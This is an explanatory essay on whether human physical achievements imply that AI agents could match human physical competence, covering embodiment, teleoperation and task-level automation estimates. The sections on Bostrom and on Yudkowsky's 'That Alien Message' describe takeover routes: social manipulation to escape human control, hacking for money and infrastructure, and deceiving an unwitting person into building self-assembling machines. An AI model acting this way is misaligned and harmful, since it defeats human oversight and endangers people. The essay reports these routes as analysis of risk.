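# Does human competence in the physical world show that artificial agents could match it?

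## The inference from human to artificial competence

Physical competence is the ability to reliably bring about intended changes in the material world, including through tools and other people. Humans have built bridges, semiconductor factories and rockets that carried people to the Moon, and no other known species has done anything similar. An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from the human record that an artificial agent of comparable intelligence could do comparable things. Others reply that human success depended on bodies, practice, institutions or slow experiment, which such an agent may lack.

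Some forecasts of rapid economic growth depend on this inference. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that robots will proliferate once AI can do human cognitive work, and that a fully automated economy could then double its output roughly every year. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do the work humans can do.) Eliezer Yudkowsky put the underlying idea more simply in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that attributes the footprints on the Moon to the power of the human brain.

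### The premises

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Humans have carried out large physical works.
2. Their intelligence was the main reason they could.
3. An artificial agent could have intelligence comparable to theirs.
4. Whatever else the works required, such as machines, materials, helpers and time, the agent could obtain or do without.
5. So an artificial agent could carry out comparable physical works.

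Informal versions of the argument usually omit premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. For example, an engineer alone on an island is as intelligent as she was before, but she cannot build a suspension bridge.

The works in premise 1 undisputedly exist, but the word "humans" can mean single people or whole societies. No one person has built a chip factory. If only large groups with inherited knowledge can do so, the agent in premise 3 has to match such a group, not just one clever person. Bakshi (2026) takes a similar view in *What General Intelligence Requires*, arguing that even an intelligence described in the singular has collective preconditions, including institutions and the transmission of knowledge.

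A critic can also deny premise 2, that intelligence was the main reason. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute human achievement to enormous "communities of knowledge", which written language made possible. They say the most distinctive accomplishments also required four other ingredients: invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. Their examples are symphonies and scientific theories, but the same doubt applies to building bridges. If human achievement depended partly on having a body, an agent that matched humans only in reasoning would lack part of what made that achievement possible.

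Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts. The body need not resemble an animal's. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts any decision system that senses or acts through a physical interface, so a laboratory robot that pipettes liquids from a fixed script is embodied, but a program that picks the next experiment for a person to carry out is not. Writers also use "embodiment" for the thesis that intelligence or skill depends on having a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) rejects that thesis for intelligence, arguing that symbols must be tied to something outside themselves but that an agent can meet this requirement without a physical presence.

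The argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means what cognitive tests measure, premise 3 is fairly easy to accept, but it is doubtful that intelligence alone explains the bridges. If it means whatever enabled people to build the bridges, including manual skill and the ability to run a building site, premise 2 is true almost by definition, but premise 3 assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove.

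Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny premise 3 outright. They accept that the mind is material, but reject the argument that a machine could therefore, in principle, do what a brain does. The argument is that the brain is a finite physical system governed by physical law, and that, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computing machine (in the strict version, a quantum computer) can simulate any such system. Landgrebe and Smith regard this principle as an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that the simulation would need equations and a starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can obtain these.

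Their broader objection concerns learning from data. They hold that people and their environments are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that averages over one observed history need not match averages over all the histories that could have occurred. Good performance on past data would then not guarantee good performance in a new situation. A defender of premise 3 can reply that an agent might match what people accomplish without simulating a brain. This reply answers the objection about the 10²⁶ particles but not the one about learning.

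Most of the practical disagreement is about premise 4. An actuator is a device that turns a control signal into movement or force, such as a motor, a robot arm or a crane. Software that controls no actuator can still change the material world, but only through people or machines that others run. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, Binder's version of the inference is that AGI would match people at the physical tasks they already do remotely if it had suitable actuators. One can accept this and still doubt that the machines would be available, or that they would be enough, since some physical processes, such as the hardening of concrete, take the same time whoever directs the work.

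### Three claims and the evidence for each

The conclusion that an agent "could" carry out comparable works can mean any of three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

- The possibility claim: some artificial agent could have physical competence comparable to that of humans.
- The transfer claim: an agent that matches humans at cognitive work would also match them at physical work, if it had suitable machines to control.
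- The present claim: the AI systems that exist now have physical competence comparable to that of humans.

A single machine with the relevant competence, however expensive or strange, would prove that artificial agents could match humans in the physical world. The failures of existing robots are only weak evidence against this claim, because a better machine may come later. To refute it, a critic needs an argument that covers every machine anyone could build. Landgrebe and Smith offer such an argument.

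To test the transfer claim, a researcher would need a system that matches educated adults across a wide range of cognitive tests. She would then give that system and a group of human novices the same machine, sensor readings and hours of practice, and see whether the system kept up. Cognitive scores alone are not enough to test the claim. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar for AGI at the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators or sensors. A perfect score on their scale would satisfy the "if" half of the transfer claim without showing whether the other half holds. According to *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a system could score 95% on a weighted version of such tests and still lack motor control, touch feedback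 or the ability to find its way around a real building.

The line between cognitive and physical competence is partly a matter of definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, and one of them, "generation", covers producing motor movements as well as speech and text. On that scheme, a system that matched humans in all ten faculties would already have some physical skill, so the transfer claim would be partly true by definition. Burnell and colleagues nonetheless insist that developers also test a system end to end in the work it will do, since they do not treat their own tests as sufficient. Binder considers the opposite definition, in which AGI includes programming and paperwork but excludes operating machines. He grants that such a system is logically possible but thinks it unlikely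 given how the technology is developing.

The claim that artificial agents could match human physical competence has to be supported by measured performance, by named systems under stated conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates why a fluent explanation is not enough. A system may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and yet be unable to estimate its mass, grip it firmly, notice that it is starting to slip or adjust the force of its fingers. The monograph therefore proposes that evaluators count unaided successes separately from successes with human help, and include every failed attempt in the total. It also gives a formula for how much risk a clean record leaves open. If a machine completes N independent trials without an incident, and the chance of an incident is the same in each, the upper 95% confidence bound on that chance is 1 −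 0.05^(1/N). For a hundred clean trials, the bound is still about 3%.

Failures also need careful interpretation. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a system does on a given test, and competence, what it is able to do. For example, a robot with one badly placed camera may drop a part that it could have held with better equipment. Claims about current systems also need a date, because the systems change from month to month. In September 2026, Isola wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* that researchers were still debating whether large language models can take full control of robots.

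### What one example can prove

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. Humans are physical systems with physical competence, so no law of nature rules such competence out. Concluding that artificial agents could match it also requires assuming that nothing essential depends on the system's having been born rather than manufactured. Landgrebe and Smith attack this assumption, but it is a modest one, and many readers will grant it.

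The transfer claim is further away because it is a generalisation. Let C(x) mean that an agent x has human-level cognitive ability, M(x) that it has suitable machines to control, and P(x) that it has physical competence. The human record establishes

∃x (C(x) ∧ M(x) ∧ P(x)),

that is, at least one kind of agent has all three. The transfer claim is

∀x ((C(x) ∧ M(x)) → P(x)),

that every agent with the cognitive ability and the machines has the competence as well. One favourable case cannot establish a statement about all cases. This case is also less informative than it looks, because human cognition normally comes together with a body, a childhood spent handling objects and a society full of teachers, and the record does not show which of them did the work. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Bakshi describes the field as working from a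 sample of one, and proposes to ask of each human trait whether any general intelligence would require it or whether the only available instance merely happens to have it. That is the right question to ask about hands, for example, but human builders, nearly all of whom have hands, are a poor sample from which to answer it.

Human competence gives the least support to the claim about present artificial agents. The fact that people can weld is no evidence that a particular robot can. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, some neural network with a single hidden layer approximates the function as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is an existence result, which leaves open whether training on a finite amount of data will ever find that network. Similarly, the existence of human builders shows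 that the problem has a solution, but not that engineers' present methods will reach one.

### Building a bridge

Suppose a town wants a road bridge over a river, with steel girders resting on concrete piers. Building it requires at least eight things, and it helps to ask whether each belongs to a mind, a body or a society.

Somebody has to sound the riverbed, measure the height of each pier and see that a girder is hanging crooked. This sensing requires a body, in the broad sense that something physical has to be at the river, but the mind that interprets the observations can be in an office a hundred kilometres away.

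Control of movement is harder to split up. When a crane lowers a girder, an ironworker catches the hanging steel, lines it up and bolts it in place, correcting his grip and stance as it swings. A crane driver does part of this job with levers, although the skill seems as clearly tied to a body as any. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance through sensors and a control link, goes further. It removes the operator's body from the site but still uses the operator's judgement, which is why some writers base an argument for the transfer claim on it. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) cautions that a robot under remote command lacks the autonomy of a true AI agent. A film of a teleoperated robot tying steel reinforcement would therefore be evidence of what the robot's arms can do, but not of what its software can do.

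Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have written down or could write down, such as the strength of a grade of steel, the design code for road bridges and the drawings for a particular bridge. It took a society generations of tests and bridge collapses to produce this knowledge, but a mind can learn it from documents without repeating that work.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. A foreman may know from the way wet concrete slumps off a shovel that the batch is wrong, but be unable to give a rule for it. Of the eight, tacit knowledge is the hardest to assign to a mind, a body or a trade, because the foreman has it in his head, got it through his hands and eyes over many years, and probably learned where to look from an older foreman. Someone who thinks it belongs to a mind will find the transfer claim much easier to believe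 than someone who thinks it belongs to a body or a trade.

The builders also have to predict how far a girder will swing in a given wind and how much a pier will settle in twenty years. A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes how a robot can use one to try out an action internally before risking it in reality. Such a model need not be a complete simulation, but Chai and Railton emphasise in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that it should encode causes so that an agent can plan with it. Prediction is more clearly a mental ability than anything else discussed here, although bridge engineers rely on software and on tables that other people worked out for much of it.

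Many people together supply the organisation needed to build a bridge. Surveyors, divers, steel fabricators and concrete crews have to arrive in the right order, trust one another's work and expect to be paid. An artificial agent could take part without any actuators of its own. Chai and Railton use the term "situated agency" for a capacity to interact with the surroundings and with other agents in order to get things done, and they note that some situated agents act only indirectly, by communicating with people who do the physical work. They use "embodied agency" for direct action through some mechanism like a body. A site manager who builds a bridge without ever touching a tool is doing something close to the indirect kind.

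The materials for a bridge come from mines, mills, cement works and refineries that existed before anyone thought of building it. They depend on a society, or on the industrial equipment it has accumulated. Intelligence can reduce the amount of material needed but cannot replace it.

Permission comes entirely from society. The town must own the land or have rights over it, a planning authority must consent, and an inspector must sign off the finished structure before traffic may use it. *Physical AI* makes a related distinction when it treats detecting a danger, having the means to intervene and having the authority to act as separate requirements for safety. Unlike with the other seven, a builder who lacked permission might still manage to put up the bridge if nobody stopped the work. But a bridge is large and slow to build, so the neighbours and the police would have months to stop it.

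## The argument from what humans have built

People who doubt that software could accomplish much in the physical world often list what it lacks, such as a body, money, tools and factories. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky replies that humans once lacked nearly all of these too. He describes human ancestors of five million years ago as an observer might have seen them. Their soft fingers were too weak to break a tree. They needed steel to cut stone, but their bodies did not produce it and no steel blades lay on the ground. They could not generate enough heat to melt metal, and their fingers were far too big to rearrange DNA. Their descendants learned to do all of these things anyway.

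Humans built their technology through a chain of tools. People can strike one stone against another to make a sharp edge, cut wood with it, burn the wood, and use a hot enough fire to produce copper and later iron. Money has a similar history. When people ask where an AI would get money, Yudkowsky answers that the first humans had none either, and that their species invented it.

The observer would also have overestimated how long flight would take. Going by the pace of evolution, he would have expected these animals to need at least another ten million years before they could fly between continents. Humans managed it much sooner because they could design wings instead of waiting to evolve them.

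This answers the objection that an agent can never obtain what it lacks at the start, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular agent will obtain it. Even in Yudkowsky's account the animals have fingers, which are actuators, whereas a program on a server has none. He asks why an AI should need a robot body to do anything interesting over the internet, so he seems to consider a network connection an adequate substitute. A connection is in one respect a better start than fingers, because it gives access to existing factories, banks and delivery firms. But the people who run them can refuse to help, an obstacle the animals did not face when they worked with flint.

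Yudkowsky also uses "intelligence" broadly, to mean something closer to whatever enabled people to build bridges than to what cognitive tests measure. He objects to picturing intelligence as that of a chess grandmaster or an unworldly professor, and he counts charisma as a product of the brain too.

### From thinking to power

Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence*, attributes the dominant position of humans to capabilities that their brains have and other animals' brains lack. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Bostrom argues that a machine which surpassed humans in general intelligence could become extremely powerful in its turn. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists six abilities that he thinks would matter most to a machine trying to take control of the world:

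- intelligence amplification, with which it could improve its own mind;
- strategy, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money.

None of the six is a manual skill, so the physical results come indirectly, through money, other people and new inventions. An agent might not need all six at the start, since it could use one ability to acquire others. A machine that was good at AI research, for example, might build itself better social skills. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* describes several such routes. An agent with plenty of money and ordinary human persuasiveness could get researchers to work for it.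 It could raise the money by hacking or by productive work, and inventing new technology would also earn it money if it understood the economy.

These conversions are easy to believe partly because Bostrom starts with such a high level of ability. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The transfer claim concerns an agent that merely matches people. Such an agent would gain other abilities in familiar ways, as a person with money does by hiring a builder.

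Bostrom thinks that even a set of abilities no greater than humanity's own would be enough, in the long run, to take over much of the reachable universe. But he assumes the agent is patient, alert to dangers that could destroy it, free of internal conflict and without opponents, and few human builders have met those conditions.

### How much a fast mind could infer

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* concerns two other possible advantages of an artificial mind, speed and better use of data. In it, the average person is as clever as very bright people are today, and one day the stars begin to flicker. Each second one star becomes brighter or dimmer by a fixed factor, conveying one bit. The flickering stops after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits. By then people have noticed that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell.

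After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. When a second grid arrives ten years later, its first 128 bits discredit every leading version of the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and little in the later pictures is surprising.

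The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim beings, whose computer is probably running the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans talk them into providing internet access, read their physics papers and send orders to their laboratories. They finally get an unsuspecting person in the senders' world to mix vials that produce tiny self-assembling machines. The process takes half a billion years of the humans' time but only three days of the senders'.

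The story is meant to show that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of what he observed. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He grants that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so n bits can narrow the field by a factor of at most 2ⁿ. Twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones.

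His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight and updates those weights with each observation. No real agent could run it, because it needs unlimited computing power, but it shows how far human reasoning falls short of the best possible reasoning.

The story is weak evidence because its author chose both the physics and the gullibility of the senders. Considering a hypothesis is also far from having a tested design, and people dispute how much of that gap an agent could close without experiments. The humans' success also depends heavily on speed, since fitting half a billion years into three days gives them an advantage of about sixty billion to one. Even as a whole civilisation, they still need the senders' laboratories and a pair of hired hands to make anything. The story therefore fits Bostrom's picture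 of indirect power better than the idea of a mind that needs no help.

### What brains and experts suggest

Brains are physical systems, and the energy they need does not look prohibitive for a machine. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a small laptop, and an artificial system can draw thousands of times more.

Evolution also shaped the brain under constraints that have nothing to do with engineering. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala lists several. The birth canal limits the size of the head, neurons use a lot of energy and signal slowly, and wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. He sees no reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at exactly these biological limits.

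Defenders of the argument add that modest differences between brains can accompany large differences in achievement. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Sotala follows Yudkowsky in inferring that steady gains in intelligence do not always need exponentially more hardware, although the step from ape to human probably needed better algorithms.

Sotala also cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people for decades. Among those in the ablest 1% of the population, 3.8% of the bottom quarter had earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the top quarter. The figure was 19% among the ablest one in 10,000 and about 1% among people in general.

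These people all had human bodies and grew up in much the same society, so neither hands nor the existence of factories can explain the differences between them. That makes the study more informative on this point than any comparison with apes. But the finding is still a correlation, and people with more ability may also have had better schooling or stronger ambition. A patent also records only an invention, which other people may have had to build.

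Sotala asks what makes human experts good in order to judge how far a machine could improve on people. He concludes from research by the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson that experts have built up mental representations, which are stored patterns that let them recognize what matters in a situation, what to expect and what to do. A novice has to reason through the options and often still does badly.

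Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than such a small fire should have made it, and it was oddly quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Sotala's explanation is that he had automatically compared the scene with the kitchen fires he knew and found that it did not fit.

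People acquire such patterns through practice, but only where the work provides feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which test pilots, soil judges, livestock judges and grain inspectors perform well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists perform badly. The successful groups tend to face similar tasks repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. Many of them judge physical things, which suggests that the physical world often provides stable cues an agent can learn from. This gives some support to the inference from humans to machines.

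Sotala thinks that a machine could improve on experts in two ways, the first of which is better simulation. Klein found that people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited, whereas computer models can handle tens of thousands of variables. Even small improvements in simulation may make predictions much more accurate. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors. But the questions were mostly about politics, and it is a guess that the result also applies to physical problems such as predicting how a bridge pier will settle.

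The second is learning. Sotala disputes that a machine would have to learn slowly by interacting with the world. Chess players improve by studying published games, predicting the grandmaster's next move and checking whether they were right. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. A machine could study many such records at once. But Sotala admits that a computer can simulate chess and Go perfectly, and that physics would probably require new experiments. His best candidates for learning from records are mathematics, software security and social behaviour, so his case is weaker for physical work than for most other kinds.

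He expects even a very capable AI to adapt as events unfold, as a strong chess player does, rather than draw up a single plan that covers every contingency. He sees a reasonable chance that it would come to outperform people in many fields.

### Objections to the argument

Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial reply to the objection that humans are a sample of one. He writes that humans used the same mental power to tame fire, cultivate wheat, cure smallpox and build aeroplanes. Natural selection had not prepared humans to build aeroplanes, so each success is some evidence that the ability is general. But the successes are not independent, because creatures with the same kind of body achieved all of them and the later ones drew on the earlier ones.

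A subtler version of the objection concerns the origin of intelligence. Some writers argue that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument ignores a selection effect. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its members would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, exactly as they would if it arose almost everywhere. They therefore cannot infer from this observation alone how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

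Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that avoids this problem, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and cases in which separate lineages developed similar traits. In slides published by MIRI, Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants. Humans' last common ancestor with octopuses, the most distant relatives of the three, resembled a flatworm. Considerable intelligence seems to have evolved fairly easily from such beginnings. Shulman is left with three explanations. Human-level intelligence may also evolve easily, the last step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had, by rare luck, a nervous system that was easy to extend.

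Engineers would not want to repeat the entire evolution of intelligence. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an Alignment Forum entry, Bostrom and Shulman argue that matching the computation behind it would take more than another century of Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The selection effect and this estimate both bear on how difficult intelligence is to create. Neither suggests that creating it is impossible, since evolution did so, even if by luck.

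The comparison with other apes raises a different problem, because humans differ from chimpanzees not only in their brains but also in their hands, upright walk, long childhoods and ways of cooperating, and these changed together over millions of years. In a related criticism of Bostrom, which *Superintelligence 8* reproduces, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that much larger increases in brain size and complexity preceded the human one without any comparable gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer may be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, larger and more complex but not correspondingly more powerful.

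A defender of the argument can answer Davis by supposing that technology requires a threshold level of intelligence. Elephants may fall below it, but an agent that matches humans would by definition be above it. If so, Davis's point is mainly an objection to the expectation that a superhuman mind would gain superhuman power.

The threshold reply does not separate the brain from everything that changed along with it. To do that, its defenders can point to the traits that specialists have proposed as decisive in humans. One participant in the reading group names the abilities to use symbols, to process recursive structures (such as phrases within phrases) and to share intentions with others. All three are mental abilities, which a machine might have without hands. But sharing intentions is little use to an agent with no partners, and a list of proposed traits does not show that a mind could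 do the physical work by itself. Chimpanzees show that grasping hands are not enough for technology, but no known species has developed it without some means of handling objects.

The length of prehistory is harder to explain away. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time nobody smelted metal or wrote anything down. Another participant in the reading group argues that what people could do 20,000 years ago was closer to what chimpanzees can do than to what people can do today. Someone replies that those people, unlike chimpanzees, had already spread over most of the planet. The first participant accepts this but adds that changes in intelligence cannot account for the enormous rise in human capabilities since then. If brains stayed much the same, the obvious explanation is the knowledge that societies accumulated.

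Defenders reply that an artificial agent would not have to start over, because it could read what people have written, and that it might think much faster than they do. This fairly answers the complaint about slowness, but Yudkowsky's case is impressive because the first humans started with almost nothing. An agent that inherits most of what people have learned may well do better than early humans did, but what they achieved is then poor evidence of how it would fare.

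If minds are physical, these objections do not defeat the possibility claim, because none of them identifies anything required for human competence that only a living thing could supply. But the argument does not support the present claim.

The history of what humans have built supports only a weaker form of the transfer claim. An agent that starts without tools and money will not necessarily fail, and differences in ability among people do seem to affect what they achieve. People who think nearly all the skill in building is mental can reasonably take this as a strong hint that an agent with suitable machines would succeed, but it proves little to those who think much of the skill lies in the hands or in a trade.

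## The argument from remote operation of machines

Teleoperation comes closer to separating mental skill from manual skill than the record of what humans have built, which cannot show how much each contributed. This is because the operator supplies the judgement and a remote-controlled machine does the physical work. If the two together can do a skilled job, the machine is good enough for that job, and an artificial agent with the operator's abilities could take the operator's place.

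People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, as Binder notes. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through machines. Soviet operators drove the rover Lunokhod 1 on the Moon with a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. Mars is too far away for live driving, so ground crews have programmed each day's work for the rovers there in advance.

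Engineers relied on human operators partly because they had no good substitute. Scientific American's *Teleoperators* (1989) described the machines as a way to work in remote or hostile places without fully autonomous robots. In *Getting on with the job*, Loughlin (1999) found that most specialists considered a fully autonomous robot neither possible at the time nor desirable, although they saw benefits in automating single operations such as changing a tool.

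### Two versions of the argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a cheap algorithm that could teleoperate a robot exactly as well as an ordinary person could with the same robot, sensors, common sense and hours of practice. He thinks that manufacturing such robots would immediately become wildly profitable, and that billions of them would exist within a few years. He points out that teleoperated robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms. They also cost little compared with human salaries, even though manufacturers make few of them. He concludes that the right software would be enough to make robots widespread.

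This argument is easier to defend than the transfer claim, because Byrnes supposes that the algorithm has every ability the operator uses, wherever those abilities came from. It doesn't address whether a system that matched people at cognitive work would have those abilities.

His estimate of the hardware is open to doubt. If remotely operated robots were cheap and nearly as capable as workers, employers in rich countries could hire people in poorer ones to run them, yet remotely operated robots are rare in ordinary workplaces. This is partly because an employer who buys such a robot still has to pay the operator, and Binder says remote control was worthwhile only when a person could not be physically present. But that does not explain why so few firms use it to hire cheaper labour abroad. The reason may be that robots are hard to operate well. A robot in an extreme environment often needs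 several specialists to operate it, and even experts struggle to avoid collisions.

In the fifth part of his series on an AI industrial explosion, Binder goes further than Byrnes by trying to derive the operator's abilities from cognitive ones. His version of the argument has roughly these steps:

1. People already do many physical tasks at a distance, such as running factories, teleoperating robots and performing surgery.
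2. AGI can do essentially all remote work. To do so it must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.
3. A system with those skills can learn to operate most machines, much as a person given the controls becomes passable within a few hours and proficient within months.
4. Suitable machines for most physical tasks either exist already or need only ordinary engineering.
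5. So AGI could do most physical work.

Fine control of force and motion is the hardest case for step 3, because the large models that would make the judgements are too slow to correct a grip from moment to moment. Binder does not regard this as a permanent limit. A faster model might make these corrections alone, and developers already combine slow reasoning with a fast controller.

For step 4, Binder relies on what machines have done under human control or from fixed programs. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to plan every motion in advance. This planning and installation can cost several times as much as the arm. More recently, researchers have recorded people teleoperating robots to do a wide range of light household and tabletop jobs, mostly with grippers much simpler than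 a human hand. These recordings contain few examples of robots using tools or exerting much force, and Binder is unsure whether this is because of the machines' limits or the researchers' interests. He does not think a robot needs a human-like hand for most tasks, so the shortcomings of robot hands trouble him less than they trouble Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

### How much of the work needs hands

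Binder is interested in an industrial economy that can reproduce itself, which does not require machines to take over every human job. The first part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they reinvested everything they produced. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish, so it hardly matters to his argument whether robots could wait tables or look after babies.

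Binder then examines what people in the remaining occupations do, using the detailed work activities listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities into five categories by what it would take to automate them. The first row of the table below combines two of these categories.

| Kind of task | Share of labour | How Binder would automate it |
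|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half | Drop it, or give it to an AI without a body |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% | Add sensors and let an AI send the control signals |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part | 8% | Install sensors, with drones or four-legged robots where they have to move |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Use robot arms, mobile robots and redesigned workplaces |

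The remote tasks are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Binder argues that people can master even the hardest machine-operating tasks in several thousand hours at most, and that an AI of similar ability could learn them much faster.

Binder divides the manual third by occupation. Factory jobs make up half of it, field work 32%, and installation, maintenance and repair 18%. Factories are the easiest to automate because their designers can remove much of the variation. Field workers have to cope with weather, dirt and irregular ground, though he thinks that most of what they still do by hand in industrial construction is coarse and heavy enough for machines. Repair is harder because breakdowns are not routine, and the repairer often has to reach into cramped spaces that somebody else laid out. Since manual work is 33% of all labour in this economy, factory tasks account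 for 16 or 17% of the total, field tasks for about 11%, and the hardest group for only about 6%.

But a small share of labour can matter a great deal, because a whole plant may stop if nobody can replace a failed pump, however few hours its mechanics normally work. The boundaries between the groups are also rough, as Binder says, because factory workers do some repairs and much maintenance is routine.

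The shares also depend on judgements about what each activity involves. *Stable Geometry, Reversing Poles* (Gao and Huang, 2026) splits 1,961 of these O*NET activities into 15,817 "micro-actions", about eight each. At that level of detail, an activity can easily belong to more than one of Binder's categories. To inspect a gearbox, for example, a mechanic may first have to take off its cover, which requires hands even if the inspection itself only requires eyes. For construction, Binder says the rigorous method would be to grade every task by how far machines can already do it, and to look for ways around the difficult ones. He has not done this, so his optimism about building sites is an informed impression.

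Counting jobs gives a very different result from counting tasks. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 97% of civilian workers in 2018, and 100% of accountants, had jobs that required fine manipulation, a category that excludes typing. This is compatible with Binder's 33%, because a job can require fine manipulation even if most of its tasks do not. But an employer who wanted to replace workers one at a time would need robots with reasonably good hands for almost every job. Binder's figures are more relevant to a firm that can reorganise the work, giving the paperwork to software and grouping the manual tasks where machines can do them.

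### The tasks that resist

Binder guesses that if engineers had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks and could do a larger portion only awkwardly. He is least confident about work with soft or flexible materials, work done by feel, and work that requires strong force in an awkward position.

Assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines, is an example of the first. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but no machine lays out a whole harness. The cables have no fixed shape, and nearly every harness is different. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps.

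Binder considers blind work the hardest problem. A mechanic may have to fasten a connector behind a flange or find a screw inside a cabinet by touch alone, and current grippers have almost no sense of touch. He is less worried about force, because a person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could similarly clamp itself to a heavy base.

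The difficulty of a task can depend on whether the robot has to do it the way a human does. The research firm SemiAnalysis classed delicate, force-dependent tasks, including driving a screw onto the correct threads, as still in research in 2025. Binder's reply to such examples is that factories have screwdriving stations that detect a misaligned thread from the torque, the twisting force on the screw. Both can be right, since the task is easier for a station that receives parts in a known position than for a robot that has to find the hole in an unfamiliar machine.

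Redesign can therefore make some resistant tasks unnecessary. Builders can assemble a power room in a factory and deliver it as a unit, and mechanics can swap out a failed module and repair it on a bench. In new plants, engineers could lay cables where machines can reach them and use pins and fittings that guide parts into place. Redesign does little for old buildings and equipment, where Binder expects people to keep some of the work.

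Binder adds that production could keep growing even if machines could not do a few of the tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, output could grow twentyfold before it required more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. That works best if the task is easy to learn. He expects instructions from an AI to make people productive at unfamiliar manual work with little training, which is believable for plugging in a cable but less so for welding a pipe in a confined space. Even so, any task that machines could not do would still be an exception to the transfer claim.

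Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* is less hopeful about the hardware. It argues that existing robots could not do everything people can, even if a superintelligent AI found the best possible learning algorithm for them and simulated their surroundings perfectly. Binder agrees about existing robots but expects AI to help design better ones. He estimates that this would add little delay, which is harder to check than his claim that present machines can already do many tasks.

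### What the operator brings

A person who sits down at the controls for the first time has already spent decades lifting, pouring and catching things, and knows what a slack cable will do when the load comes on. The few hours that people need to become passable operators may therefore be a poor guide to how long a system without that experience would take. Byrnes avoids this difficulty by supposing an algorithm that performs as well as a person after the same practice, but that algorithm must already contain whatever the operator learned as a child.

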